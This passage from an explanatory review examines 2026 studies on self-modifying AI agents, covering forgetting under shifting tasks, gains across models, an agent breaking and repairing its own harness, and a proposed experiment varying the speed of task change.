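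Forgetting was worst when similar requests called for opposite behaviour. Meta-Harness first learned to ask for missing details, and did so in 61% of the cases where it needed to. It then practised on complete requests, where asking counts as an error, and rewrote its instructions to say that it should act at once. Afterwards, it asked in only 8.5% of the cases where it needed to.

This failure looks avoidable, because one rule covers both kinds of request: ask if a necessary detail is missing, and otherwise act. An agent with that rule would not need to relearn anything when the blocks change. Meta-Harness instead adopted a simpler rule that fitted the latest tasks.

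ReasoningBank stores its lessons separately, so new ones don't overwrite old ones. But it always retrieves a lesson, even when none covers the subject, so an agent facing its first request with missing details gets advice about databases. It also can't distinguish complete from incomplete requests by their wording. At the end of the workflow stream, it retrieved a lesson from complete requests for 52% of the requests with missing details, and the agent's gain on requests with missing details had fallen from 12.5 to 4.5 points.

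To see how much of the trouble came from tasks arriving in blocks, Chen and colleagues also shuffled the compound stream's four groups together at random, which kept the proportions of tasks constant throughout. GEPA's final gain was 0.9 points on the shuffled stream, compared with 5.8 when tasks arrived in blocks. ReasoningBank's gain fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.3, and Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9. GEPA's main problem therefore seems to be fitting advice for different tasks into one prompt, which it would face even if nothing drifted.

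Chen and colleagues also measure performance across all the groups rather than lag. They score every agent on every group at each checkpoint, so the best harness throughout a stream is one that handles every group well, even though the evidence shifts from group to group. The measure closest to tracking is the gain on a group just after its own block, which was positive on average for all three methods. But they measured it after 50 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent needed five tasks to adapt or all 50.

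### Five methods on three models

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, score each task as it arrives, which is closer to tracking. They took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, covering work such as programming, web research and customer service, and compared three setups: a separate copy of the agent for each benchmark, one agent working through the benchmarks in turn, and one agent given all 300 tasks in random order. Unlike Chen and colleagues' agents, these were never told whether they had succeeded, so they had to judge their own work.

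The researchers combined five self-evolving methods with three language models, all of which now have newer successors. The table gives the average gain over the same model without self-evolution, in percentage points:

| Model | Score without self-evolution | Separate benchmarks | Benchmarks in turn | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
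| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

The benefit doesn't rise steadily with model strength. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weak model fails too often to collect useful experience, while a strong one has less left to learn. This is plausible, particularly for agents that judge their own work, since a weak model may also store wrong answers as lessons.

The evidence for it is weak, though. The ranking is based on only three models, and GPT-5.4 comes last largely because it answered only 2% of questions correctly on one benchmark of expert-level academic questions. Without self-evolution, it did better than Gemini on three of the other five benchmarks. A gain of one percentage point is also only three tasks out of 300, and some results varied widely with task order. One combination averaged 50% on the customer-service tasks with a standard deviation of 36 points. Yan and colleagues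 limit the ranking to their own set-up.

Changing from one benchmark to the next did less harm than one might expect. Averaged over models and methods, agents gained 1.37 points on separate benchmarks, 0.75 on benchmarks taken in turn and 0.90 on mixed tasks. The methods differed more. ACE, which like GEPA keeps its lessons in the prompt, gained about 2.3 points both on separate benchmarks and on benchmarks taken in turn, but lost 1.3 on mixed tasks. The method that edits the whole harness lost 0.9 points on benchmarks taken in turn but gained 1.0 on mixed tasks. Chen and colleagues similarly found that their GEPA agent did worse on the mixture and their Meta-Harness agent did better.

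The three methods that retrieve stored lessons did best on mixed tasks, where each had a positive average gain. Retrieval lets an agent ignore most of what it has learned on other tasks, which seems to help more when the next task could be of any kind.

### What the final score hides

A self-modifying agent can also break itself. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through the same 80 tasks five times and rewrite its harness after every 20 tasks. They retested it on all 80 after each pass. The agent solved 34 tasks before any changes, only 6 after the fourth pass, and 43 after the fifth. It had introduced a fault into the code that assembles its messages, which it repaired during the last pass.

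Nothing in the environment had changed, so lag did not cause this drop. An agent in use would still have failed at most of its work until the repair. In a second run, on academic questions alone, the agent scored 47% on new test questions after the third pass and zero at the end. Zheng and colleagues think the mixed tasks helped the first agent recover because they included work in a command-line terminal, which exposed faults in the agent's tools.

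The same study varies how often the agent rewrites itself. The agent saw the same tasks five times in each run but collected a different number of them before each rewrite:

| Tasks before each rewrite | Planned rewrites | Score on 35 other tasks, first and last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 37.1% and 22.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0% and 57.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 37.1% and 40.0% |
| 80 | 5 | 42.9% and 25.7% |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that ten tasks per rewrite give too little evidence and 80 are too many for the agent to analyse at once. This resembles the trade-off in choosing a step size, but the results aren't enough to show which number of tasks is best. The run that collapsed and recovered used 20 tasks per rewrite, and it might have looked like the worst of the four if it had ended one pass earlier.

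Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, test directly whether agents can replace a rule that has stopped working. Their agents trade in a simulated market based partly on real price records. An agent practises for three episodes under one pattern, such as a trend in prices, and then for two more after the pattern has changed. It takes the same hidden test just before it sees the new pattern, after one episode of it, and after two. The researchers measure adaptation as the change in its score minus the change in the score of an agent that keeps nothing between episodes.

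None of the nine methods adapted by a statistically significant amount after correcting for multiple comparisons. A simple memory that draws rules from one episode at a time had the best average after two episodes, although it had done worse than no learning on ordinary new tasks. SkillBoost, which learned best when the pattern didn't change, adapted about as well as any method after one episode but kept less than half of that gain after two. Two episodes are very little evidence, so the result doesn't rule out slower adaptation.

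Lin and colleagues also found rare but large losses that the averages don't show. An agent called SkillOpt practised one kind of market and then three unrelated ones. Its score on the first kind fell in 21% of cases, slightly less often than for the agent that keeps nothing, whose score varies only by chance. But in the worst tenth of cases, SkillOpt lost an average of 12.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the other agent.

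The agents had more trouble recognising good rewrites than finding them. When an agent proposed four rewrites instead of one, the best of the four was better than the single rewrite, but the agent often failed to choose it. Stricter acceptance rules cut the share of harmful choices from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agent then missed a better version in 16.5% of cases. The rules mostly made the agent accept fewer changes, without improving its judgement of which ones would help.

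### AI-assisted design of successor models

The agents described so far keep their language model's weights fixed. AI companies also use their models to help design and train successors, which changes the weights too. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, the company reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Both findings are self-reported, and neither measures how well a model tracks changing targets. Faster research might shorten the time that a model in use stays out of date, or it might only make each new model better at the same tasks.

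### An experiment that varies the speed of change

None of these experiments varies how fast the tasks change relative to how fast the agent modifies itself. Chen and colleagues always use blocks of 50 tasks, and Yan and colleagues do the same when they present the benchmarks one after another. Lin and colleagues always change the pattern after three episodes. Zheng and colleagues vary how often the agent rewrites itself, but their tasks stay the same.

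A result for one block length can be misleading. Suppose that an agent does 5 points worse than the original for the first 20 tasks after each change, because its old rules interfere, and 10 points better from then on. Its average gain depends on how long each block lasts:

| Tasks between changes | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 25 | −2 points |
| 30 | 0 |
| 50 | +4 points |
| 200 | +8.5 points |

If the agent could adapt in ten tasks instead of 20, it would gain 4 points even with a change every 25 tasks. But it would have half as much evidence for each rewrite, so its later advantage might be less than 10 points. Only an experiment that varies both how fast the agent adapts and how often the tasks change could show when self-modification stops helping.

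Such an experiment might change the rule behind the tasks every 10, 40, 160 or 640 tasks, and let the agent rewrite itself after every 5, 20, 80 or 320. A program that the agent can't edit would score each task as it arrives and record how many tasks have passed since the last change. Several other agents would do the same tasks for comparison:

- The original agent, which never learns, shows whether self-modification helps at all.
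- An agent with a good fixed way of learning, and the same evidence and computing time, shows whether rewriting adds anything to ordinary learning.
- An agent that starts afresh from the original harness after every change shows how much old rewrites get in the way.
- An agent that someone tells the current rule shows how many errors come from the difficulty of the tasks and not from lag.

The experiment would also need two kinds of change: a few rules that return in a regular order, and new rules that appear at random moments. When the order is regular, an agent that can learn how its tasks change should recover faster from the twentieth change than from the first. When the changes are random, it may still learn to notice them sooner, but it can't learn to anticipate them.

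The main obstacle is the number of tasks needed. Four speeds of change and four speeds of rewriting make 16 combinations. Telling a success rate of 55% from one of 50% takes about 1,560 tasks per agent in each combination. Comparing just the self-modifying agent with the fixed learner would therefore take about 50,000 tasks, while the longest stream in Chen and colleagues' study has 200.
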